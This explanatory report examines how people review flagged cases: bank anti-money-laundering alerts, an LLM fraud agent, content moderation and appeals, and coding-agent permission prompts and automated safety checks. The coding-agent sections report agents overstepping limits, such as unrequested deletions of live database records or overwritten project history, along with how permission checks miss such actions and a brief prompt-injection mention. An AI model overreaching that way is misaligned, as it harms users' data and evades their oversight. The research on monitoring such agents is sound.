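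Banks also monitor payments for money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income. Their software flags unusual patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit. An analyst at the bank closes the alert or investigates further. In the United States, if the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Police and other agencies can search these reports.

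FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Institutions also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which the law requires even when no one is suspicious. *More SARs, not better ones*, by Rabihah Butler of the Thomson Reuters Institute, gives a lower figure of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for 2025. That figure excludes reports on continuing activity and corrections, which Butler estimates would add about 20%, for a total of roughly 4.9 million. The gap between the two sources' counts may also reflect the difference between fiscal and calendar years.

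The number of alerts behind these reports is harder to find. The best public count comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 American banks. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept records, a median of 4% of reports drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If both rates applied to the same bank, about one alert in 625 would lead to an inquiry. This estimate is rough because several alerts can go into one report and some reports begin with a tip from a branch. The Bank Policy Institute also represents banks that want lighter reporting duties, and the data are nine years old.

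Follow-up inquiries also understate how much the authorities use the reports, because an agency can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. FinCEN counts more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, of which 61.38 million went through agencies' own systems. A search does not show that anyone read a particular report or that it helped. In 88.6% of the criminal cases opened by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, the main subject appeared in at least one report from a financial institution, but only 11.7% of its criminal investigations began with such a report. Of those that did, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report, so about one in ten investigations began with a bank's suspicion. In many of the others, the reports may have added evidence to a case the agency was already pursuing.

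Vendors of monitoring software often say that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a vendor's blog, attributes the figure to PwC. *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, from the vendor Sanction Scanner, attributes "more than 90%" to McKinsey and 85–90% to Everest Group. All three cited sources are consulting firms, and no primary study with underlying data has surfaced. If each report came from one alert, 96% of the alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's count did not become reports, which is consistent with the vendors' claim.

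Some of those 96% may involve real laundering, so they cannot all be called false alarms in the sense used for card fraud. An analyst may close an alert on a launderer whose explanation sounded plausible, or file a report on an unusual but honest customer. The bank usually cannot find out by asking the customer, because American law forbids it to tell customers that it has reported them. Analysts can learn whether a supervisor agreed with their decision, but seldom whether the money came from crime. A model trained on their decisions would predict which alerts lead to reports, and would repeat any mistake that analysts make consistently.

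Feedback from the authorities could close part of this gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across law enforcement agencies, which makes it hard to know whether its efforts work. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* reports that GAO wants the Justice Department to collect data on how agencies use suspicious activity reports (SARs), because FinCEN receives little such data. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that has long criticised the system, argues that FinCEN still does not publish everything needed to evaluate it.

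Banks have a strong reason to report doubtful cases. Jim Richards, who formerly ran Wells Fargo's anti-money-laundering programme, told Butler that nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too much. Enforcement cases concern reports that banks filed late or not at all. In terms of the threshold formula, a missed report is far worse for a bank than an unnecessary one, and law enforcement bears much of the burden of the unnecessary ones.

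The work also varies greatly between banks. Butler cites 2019 data in which the four banks that filed the most reports sent more in one day than 80% of the rest sent in ten years. Analysts at the largest banks, which file over 500 reports a day, regularly see suspicious cases, but an analyst at an average community bank, which files fewer than one a week, has little chance to learn what a serious case looks like.

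### AI agents that investigate first

Banks are beginning to put AI agents between the automated alert and the analyst. Butler describes systems in which several agents take a case from screening through decision to documentation, and reports that these are moving from concept to deployment. With them, a small team that now handles a few cases a week could handle dozens. Richards expects this to guarantee more reports, but not necessarily better ones.

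Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 40 deserve a report. An agent investigates them all, closes 90% of the harmless ones and passes on 95% of those that deserve a report. Analysts then receive 134 cases instead of 1,000, and 38 of them, or 28%, deserve a report, compared with 4% before. The agent closes the other 866, including two that deserved a report. A supervisor who reopened closed cases at random would have to read about 290 on average to find the first of these two.

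The example assumes that the agent is good at telling the cases apart. Sharma tested this on simulated mobile-money payments in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026). A classifier first scored each payment, and the agent investigated only those with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. It could look up the payment's details, the classifier's score and the features that influenced it most, the accounts' history, and the most similar known examples of fraudulent and legitimate payments. It then had to return a verdict of "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", with a written rationale.

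The agent judged 60 cases, half of them fraudulent, without escalating any, and was right in 39 (65.0%). A rule that called a payment fraudulent if its score was at least 0.5 would have been right in 43 (71.7%). The agent disagreed with this rule in eight cases and was wrong in six of them.

In all eight disagreements, the classifier's score indicated fraud, but the agent classified the payment as legitimate because it was closer to a legitimate example than to a fraudulent one. In one case, a cash-out transaction sent 411,566.70 units of currency to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The agent's rationale listed this as the strongest evidence and the nine senders as potentially suspicious, yet its verdict was "not fraud". The payment was fraudulent, so an analyst reading the rationale would have found all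 the relevant facts but the wrong conclusion.

Sharma then devised an escalation rule that sent a case to a person when the agent disagreed with the classifier and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. It flagged two of the agent's errors and no correct decisions, but the other 19 errors went through without review. Sharma tested the rule on the same 60 cases used to devise it, so it might do worse on new ones.

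The test was also limited by the agent's model, Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones. A difference of four cases out of 60 could be chance. Half the sample was fraudulent by design, whereas only 184 of the 103,165 test payments (0.18%) that got a middling score from the basic version of the classifier were fraudulent. A newer model might well beat the classifier, but a bank would need to make the same comparison to find out, because the agent's written rationales were coherent whether its verdict was right or wrong. Sharma did not test whether the agent's work would help a human investigator, even though the paper suggests that the agent is best suited to gathering evidence.

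### How posts reach moderators

Large social media platforms sort posts in a similar way, but usually with more possible outcomes. Software compares new uploads with known illegal images and videos and removes matches at once. Classifiers score the remaining posts for each kind of violation. For example, a platform might remove a post automatically if it scores above 0.98, send it to a moderator between 0.70 and 0.98, and leave it online below 0.70 (these thresholds are invented). General moderators apply the platform's written rules to most of the queue and pass some cases to specialists, such as posts that contain a credible threat, raise a legal question or require knowledge of a particular country.

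Moderators in such a system see neither the most obvious violations nor the posts that the classifier scores as harmless. The posts they do see include many jokes, quotations, news reports and insults between friends, where the meaning depends on context. A moderator cannot phone anyone to ask what a post meant. Two trained moderators may disagree, in which case the platform records a more senior reviewer's decision as the right answer.

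User reports bring in posts that the classifier did not flag, and how much these reports matter depends on company policy. In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, the company would generally wait for a user's report before acting. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 might have been mistakes. The change should reduce wrongful removals, but it also makes what moderators see depend more on what users report. If all the members of a group approve of an abusive post, they may never report it.

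Platforms have since moved more of the review itself to AI. In August 2025, TikTok put several hundred British moderation jobs at risk in a reorganisation that relied more on AI and on offices elsewhere in Europe. The company said automation already found and took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. Meta's 2026 plan, which Hutchinson reported, went further and would replace 90% of its content review staff with AI.

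A platform would want people to review the nuanced posts that Meta employees say AI handles badly, but whether those posts reach a person depends on whether the classifier can recognise them. If it misreads a phrase in an unfamiliar dialect and gives the post a score of 0.99, the system removes the post without human review. If it gives a threat in the same dialect a score of 0.05, the threat stays online. Reserving expert moderators for difficult cases does not help with either post, because neither score marks the post as difficult.

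### Appeals and the people who make them

Appeals are a second source of exceptions, selected by users rather than by the machine. They can bring reviewers the mistakes a classifier made with high confidence, which a rule that sends only uncertain cases to review would miss. For example, someone whose post was removed for using a reclaimed insult knows what they meant and can appeal.

Users who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes a million posts automatically and 5% of the removals, or 50,000, are wrong. Users appeal one in ten of the wrong removals and one in a hundred of the correct ones, which gives 5,000 and 9,500 appeals. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 5,000 of 14,500 removals, or 34%. Taking that as the automated system's error rate would overestimate it nearly sevenfold, while dividing the reversals by all removals would give 0.5%, a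 tenth of the true rate.

The reversal rate can also change while the classifier stays the same. If the platform adds a warning that discourages half of the unjustified appeals and none of the justified ones, the rate rises from 34% to 51%. A longer form might discourage people with little time or weak language skills, including many with good cases. Reversal rates from two platforms are therefore comparable only if similar users appeal for similar reasons. Reviewers who tend to confirm the machine's decisions would also produce a low rate, which could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier is accurate.

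The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires platforms other than small companies to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain if the platform removed their post or suspended their account. They can also complain if it left online a post they had reported, so complaints can reveal misses as well as false alarms.

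Under Article 20 of the Act, platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The original decision can be fully automatic, although the platform must normally tell the content's author if it used automation. The article does not specify how much a person has to do. A moderator who studies each complaint afresh would clearly satisfy it, but one who spends a few seconds confirming an answer drafted by an AI system may not. Users who lose can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

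The Act also requires platforms to publish the number of complaints, their outcomes, the median time taken and the number of decisions reversed. For automated moderation, platforms must publish indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. These figures are a better guide to the automated system's performance than the reversals, provided that the platform measures them on a sample that includes posts nobody complained about.

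How much an appeal helps a reviewer depends on what the user can add to it. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or attach evidence, a finding Meta disputed. Without an explanation, a reviewer who does not recognise a reclaimed insult has only the post, with the same words that misled the classifier.

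## Do people catch a dangerous action when a software agent asks permission?

In the largest experiment on permission prompts from coding agents, 86% of the people who saw a dangerous command approved it. Even so, people who get these prompts have an advantage over fraud investigators and content moderators. They set the task themselves, so they know what they wanted done, and they can stop a harmful action before it happens.

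### How a permission prompt works

In a coding agent, a language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. A permission prompt pauses this loop before the software acts. Claude Code's original version ran only a few commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. These were commands the software recognised as safe, such as displaying a file. The user could approve the action, refuse it, or tell the software not to ask again.

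A programming agent runs many commands, and each can produce a permission prompt. To fix one bug, it may run the tests, install a missing package and run the tests again. Few such steps do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by its customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, nearly all of them harmless. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The approval rate rose from 93% early in the year to 97% in the company's August figures. Neither rate proves much by itself, because an attentive user would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe. Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about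 half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, and such programs can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If people do look harder at requests that seem risky, they should notice an obviously dangerous one.

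### One dangerous command per session

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the decisions of its automated check, auto mode, on the same commands.

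| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. Anthropic published these totals and the number of commands that only the tester or only the check blocked. The numbers that both blocked and that neither blocked follow by subtraction. Using the testers in addition to the check would have added little, since blocking every command that either one blocked would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

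Testers were also less likely to block a dangerous command later in a session. About 17% blocked it near the start and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether the timing was random. If it was not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the beginning.

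Tiredness could explain the decline, but so could learning. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break might cure tiredness, but it would not change that expectation. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A user would spend nearly 28 hours reading for each dangerous command they found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the command would do.

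The setting may have made testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no files of their own to lose, they were paid to take part in a coding study, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and a command unrelated to their work should have stood out. Nobody knows which influence was stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for a developer working on a live database, although that developer's rate would have to be more than six times as high to match the check.

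The comparison also favored the automated check. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas automated checks have the most trouble with actions that are acceptable only if the user meant to allow them. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the check refused in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also sells the product that performed better. The software developer Simon Willison, writing the day after publication, agreed that an automated check was better than constant requests for approval but noted that this one would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

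Willison was more doubtful about another of Anthropic's claims, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. He asked for more independent confirmation. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran with no permission check, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

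### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They probably do, but the two rates would differ even if users were equally careful with both. A safe plan can still be wrong, for instance because it leaves out a feature the user wanted, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Refusing a routine command mostly delays the work. The 39% therefore shows that people who approve nearly every command will reject a proposal when they have an opinion about it, but not that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

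Users can review a plan in plain language, usually once per task, and decide whether it describes the work they want, but to answer a permission prompt they have to work out what a line of code will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. Anthropic decided that it could not expect users of Cowork, its agent for general office work, to judge such commands, so it confined the agent to a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, that can reach only the folders the user chooses. A similar but lighter barrier in Claude Code cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it.

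Even an expert may be unable to judge a command from its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project. In one project that file deletes only the old build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. The prompt would look identical in both. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same problem in real accidents. User review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

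Better information helps people refuse unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from agents handling email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Participants approved 55% of these unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, but 24% when the display restated the restriction and described what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. With the fuller display, approval of harmless requests also fell, from 92% to 86%, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, reviewing 100 prompts would take 55 minutes.

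The volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt still refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the share in Anthropic's study. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also did better than Anthropic's testers. None of them worked in software, and they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. In both experiments the requests were few and in plain language, and a large share were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among dozens. The three studies differ in too many ways to show how much each of these conditions matters.

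Yan's results also show that fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven overreaching ones. Those seven made up 70% of the group's prompts, compared with 39% for the first group, yet the second group blocked a slightly smaller share of them (53.9%). A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, because most participants in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport about their flight without being told to.

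### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm each session's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database.

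Users chose the mode themselves, which limits what the comparison can show. In customer interviews that Anthropic published on the same day, an engineer at the software company Gusto said he switched out of auto mode and checked each action by hand when a session involved live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends reviewing such high-stakes changes personally. If many users follow that advice, the sessions where serious harm is possible will be in the manual group.

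Differences in the work done in each mode could make one look safer than the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in both modes, 10% of flagged sessions on live systems contain serious unrequested harm, compared with 1% of other flagged sessions. If work on live systems made up 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even if the modes were equally safe. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, but that does not rule out this explanation. A fair test would assign the mode at random or compare sessions with similar tasks.

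The sessions were also a selected group, since the safety systems had flagged all of them. If a blocked attempt was enough to flag a session, for instance, the auto mode group would include many sessions in which the check had already prevented the harm. That would lower the group's rate even if the same share of all sessions ended badly in both modes.

### What replaced the prompts

Auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project folder, but it sets aside users' own rules if they are broad enough to allow almost any command. The classifier, a language model, checks the remaining actions against a list of more than twenty kinds to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and turning off security logs. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision.

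The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. The second runs only if the first decides to block, and reasons through the same material. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With both stages, the system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overreaching ones.

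Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

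At the time, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checked every action. This is compatible with its August claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review, because that claim concerned typical users and the August testers were far from careful. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps, where many users could not judge a command themselves.

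The user now sees very little of what the check decides. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the March error rates, the check would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, and let two dangerous ones through. The check sends the agent a reason for each refusal, so the user may never hear of it unless the agent asks them to approve the blocked action. A few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked even if the user approves them. To carry them out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

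Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and different situations probably trigger the two limits. If false blocks occurred independently, three in a row would almost never happen by chance, so a run of three suggests that the agent keeps attempting something forbidden or that the check is repeatedly wrong about the task. The limit of twenty is easier to reach by accident, because at a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 5,000 harmless actions would produce twenty false blocks on average. The user of a very long session could then face repeated manual prompts although nothing had gone wrong. If the agent is running without a screen to show prompts, the software ends the session.

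### Checks that don't know what the user meant

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues tested these checks with 128 requests for jobs such as cleaning up files and restarting services. Each request made the goal clear but left open how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits, partly because agents often made the change by editing a file in the project folder, which the check never examined. It missed 70% of such actions that it did examine. Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose deliberately ambiguous requests.

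Other companies' checks have the same problem. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 requests. Codex's check has access to some results of earlier commands and can look up more information, and it rates both the risk of an action and how clearly the user authorised it. In the original runs, the three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions with and without a sentence from the user stating the limits, such as that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

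| | Overreaching actions approved | After the user states the limits | Permitted actions blocked | After the user states the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures rest on only 24 overreaching actions, and its check missed 13, 10 and 16 of them when it judged the same set three times. But the improvement was large for all three products. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably reduce the misses. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checks had no information about it. When the agents repeated the jobs with the limits stated, they attempted no overreaching actions in 384 runs.

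Only the user knows those unstated limits, so asking could be most useful here. Neither study tested whether users would notice the problem in a prompt. A prompt that showed only the command might not help, because a file's name does not always show who owns it. The results favour asking the user for the limits at the start, when one answer can cover the whole task. However, the experiment took its statements of the limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some of their limits, as they did in the original requests.

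Some errors remained even when the limits were clearly stated. In one such run, Codex's check rated 30 overreaching actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A reviewer who refused everything the user had ruled out would have stopped them all.

### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

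Experienced users had been moving away from step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages).

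Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The figures fit that account, but experienced users may have given the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction. The figures also don't show that interruptions prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others stopped it because they already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic's list of common reasons did not include dangerous actions.

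Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching and to understand what they see. Anthropic acknowledged in its later article on containment that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. Users who seldom read commands may also lose the ability to judge them. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Anthropic that he usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks them when needed. He once left an agent working from 10 pm until 5 am. He could review the finished code in the morning, but it would have been too late to interrupt the agent.

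The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. In the February study, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, clarified a vague request in 13% and sought approval before acting in 11%. Such questions concern what the user wants, so they are more like the plans that users often reject than the commands they nearly always approve. Claude itself classified the sessions for the study, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

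## Do people judge flagged cases as well as they would judge them otherwise?

Researchers usually use simulation to estimate how well a person and a machine will work together. They collect decisions from people who judged every case without help, combine them with the machine's answers on the same cases, and calculate how often the pair would have been right if the machine had decided some cases and passed the rest to the person. This assumes that people judge a case the same way whether or not a machine sent it to them. Learning-to-defer methods rely on the same assumption when they predict an expert's accuracy from old records.

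Flagged cases are often harder than average, so a reviewer's accuracy on them does not show by itself whether the reviewer judges them worse than they otherwise would. A moderator who is right about 95% of all posts but only 70% of flagged ones may be judging each post as well as they would without the flag. A fair test compares decisions on the same cases in and out of a flagged queue. Those decisions could differ because the queue contains an unusual mix of cases, or because the reviewer infers something from the machine's advice or the lack of it.

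### How deferral changes the mix

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) measured how three deferral methods change the mix of cases sent to people. The simplest defers the cases where the classifier is least confident. Another, from Raghu and colleagues, compares the classifier's confidence with an estimate of the person's chance of being right. The most recent trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

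One task was to recognise a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, and only 3.21% of the training images showed one. The researchers set each method to handle 90% of all cases automatically and defer the rest to people. If the deferred cases had been chosen at random, they would have included about 10% of the collapsed lungs. The three methods deferred between 38% and 48% of them.

Suppose collapsed lungs are as rare in use as in training. About 32 of 1,000 X-rays would show one, and 12 to 15 of those would be in the reviewer's queue of 100. Collapsed lungs would be four or five times as common in the queue as among all the X-rays, but most X-rays in the queue would still not show one.

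Pesenti and colleagues produced more lopsided queues in other tasks by including fewer examples of one class in the training data. In a set of galaxy photographs, that class rose from about half of the deferred images to around 90% under two methods and 67% under the third. In a set of tweets, it reached about 90% under all three. A model's predictions are less confident for a class that is rare in its training data, so it defers that class more often. A reviewer would therefore get a queue that is 90% one class mainly when that class is scarce in the training data but common in use, as could happen when a new kind of spam reaches a moderation model.

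### 150 galaxies

Pesenti and colleagues recruited volunteers online to find out how people cope with such a queue, and analysed the answers of 226. Each volunteer classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth (having visible structure, such as spiral arms). The researchers told all the volunteers that an AI model had referred these images to them because involving a person seemed safer. They randomly assigned each volunteer to a queue that was 90% smooth, evenly mixed or 90% non-smooth. All three queues drew on the same two pools of images, and no volunteers learned whether their answers were right.

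| Queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% |
| Evenly mixed | 72% | about 78% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% |

The two approximate figures follow from each group's overall accuracy. People did worse on the class that made up most of their queue and, if anything, better on the rare one. Accuracy averaged over the two classes hardly differed between the groups. But most images in a lopsided queue belonged to the class people got wrong more often, so overall accuracy was about 65% in those queues, compared with 75% in the mixed queue.

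The answers were split much more evenly than the galaxies were. According to the table, people whose queue was 90% smooth answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, and people whose queue was 90% non-smooth answered "non-smooth" about 61% of the time.

If moderators behaved this way, the harm would depend on whether the queue held mostly harmless or mostly harmful posts. With 135 harmless posts and 15 harmful ones, a moderator with the accuracy of the first group would wrongly remove about 51 harmless posts and miss two harmful ones. With 135 harmful posts and 15 harmless ones, a moderator with the accuracy of the last group would leave about 47 harmful posts online.

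Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the cause is the test-taker's effect. A student who has marked "B" five times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may doubt the next "B" because the run does not look random, and may change a correct answer. Volunteers who expected a fairly even mix of galaxies might have done the same. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, since accuracy did not change over the session.

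The researchers also looked at when volunteers switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided queues, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This did not happen in the mixed queue. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it is weaker evidence than it looks, because switches after long runs would be wrong more often even if volunteers paid no attention to the runs. In a queue that is 90% smooth, the longest runs are usually runs of "smooth", so the answer that ends one is usually "non-smooth", which is correct for few of the galaxies.

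All three groups also believed that an AI model had chosen their images. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the mix, but not whether people would have judged the same mix differently if they hadn't believed a model chose it.

### The prevalence effect

Earlier research on visual search gave reason to expect the opposite errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching a cluttered picture for an object miss it much more often when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare, and that the effect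 has proved hard to reduce.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep the prevalence of cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

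Airport screeners show the same pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at spotting them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

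A rule that flags the highest-risk cases should help reviewers, because it makes fraud far more common in the investigators' queue than in the whole stream. Permission prompts put reviewers at a disadvantage, because dangerous commands are rare.

### Better eyesight or a different cutoff?

People can miss fewer targets because they have become better at recognising them or because they have become readier to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Let *H* be the share of targets that a person reports and *F* the share of other items that the person wrongly reports as targets. Then

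sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well the person tells targets from other items. The criterion measures how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target, and a higher value means more caution.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became far more cautious about reporting one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. More misses therefore usually come with fewer false alarms. Smaller studies found larger shifts in caution, so the average may be somewhat too high, but the general finding still holds.

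The mammography results fit this account only partly. The radiologists wrongly recalled 20% of the healthy patients in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If only their cutoff had changed, the rate would have fallen to about 10%, according to the formulas. This calculation is rough because it uses only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, but it suggests that something besides prevalence also made the radiologists less accurate in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in other ways, but argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation because the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

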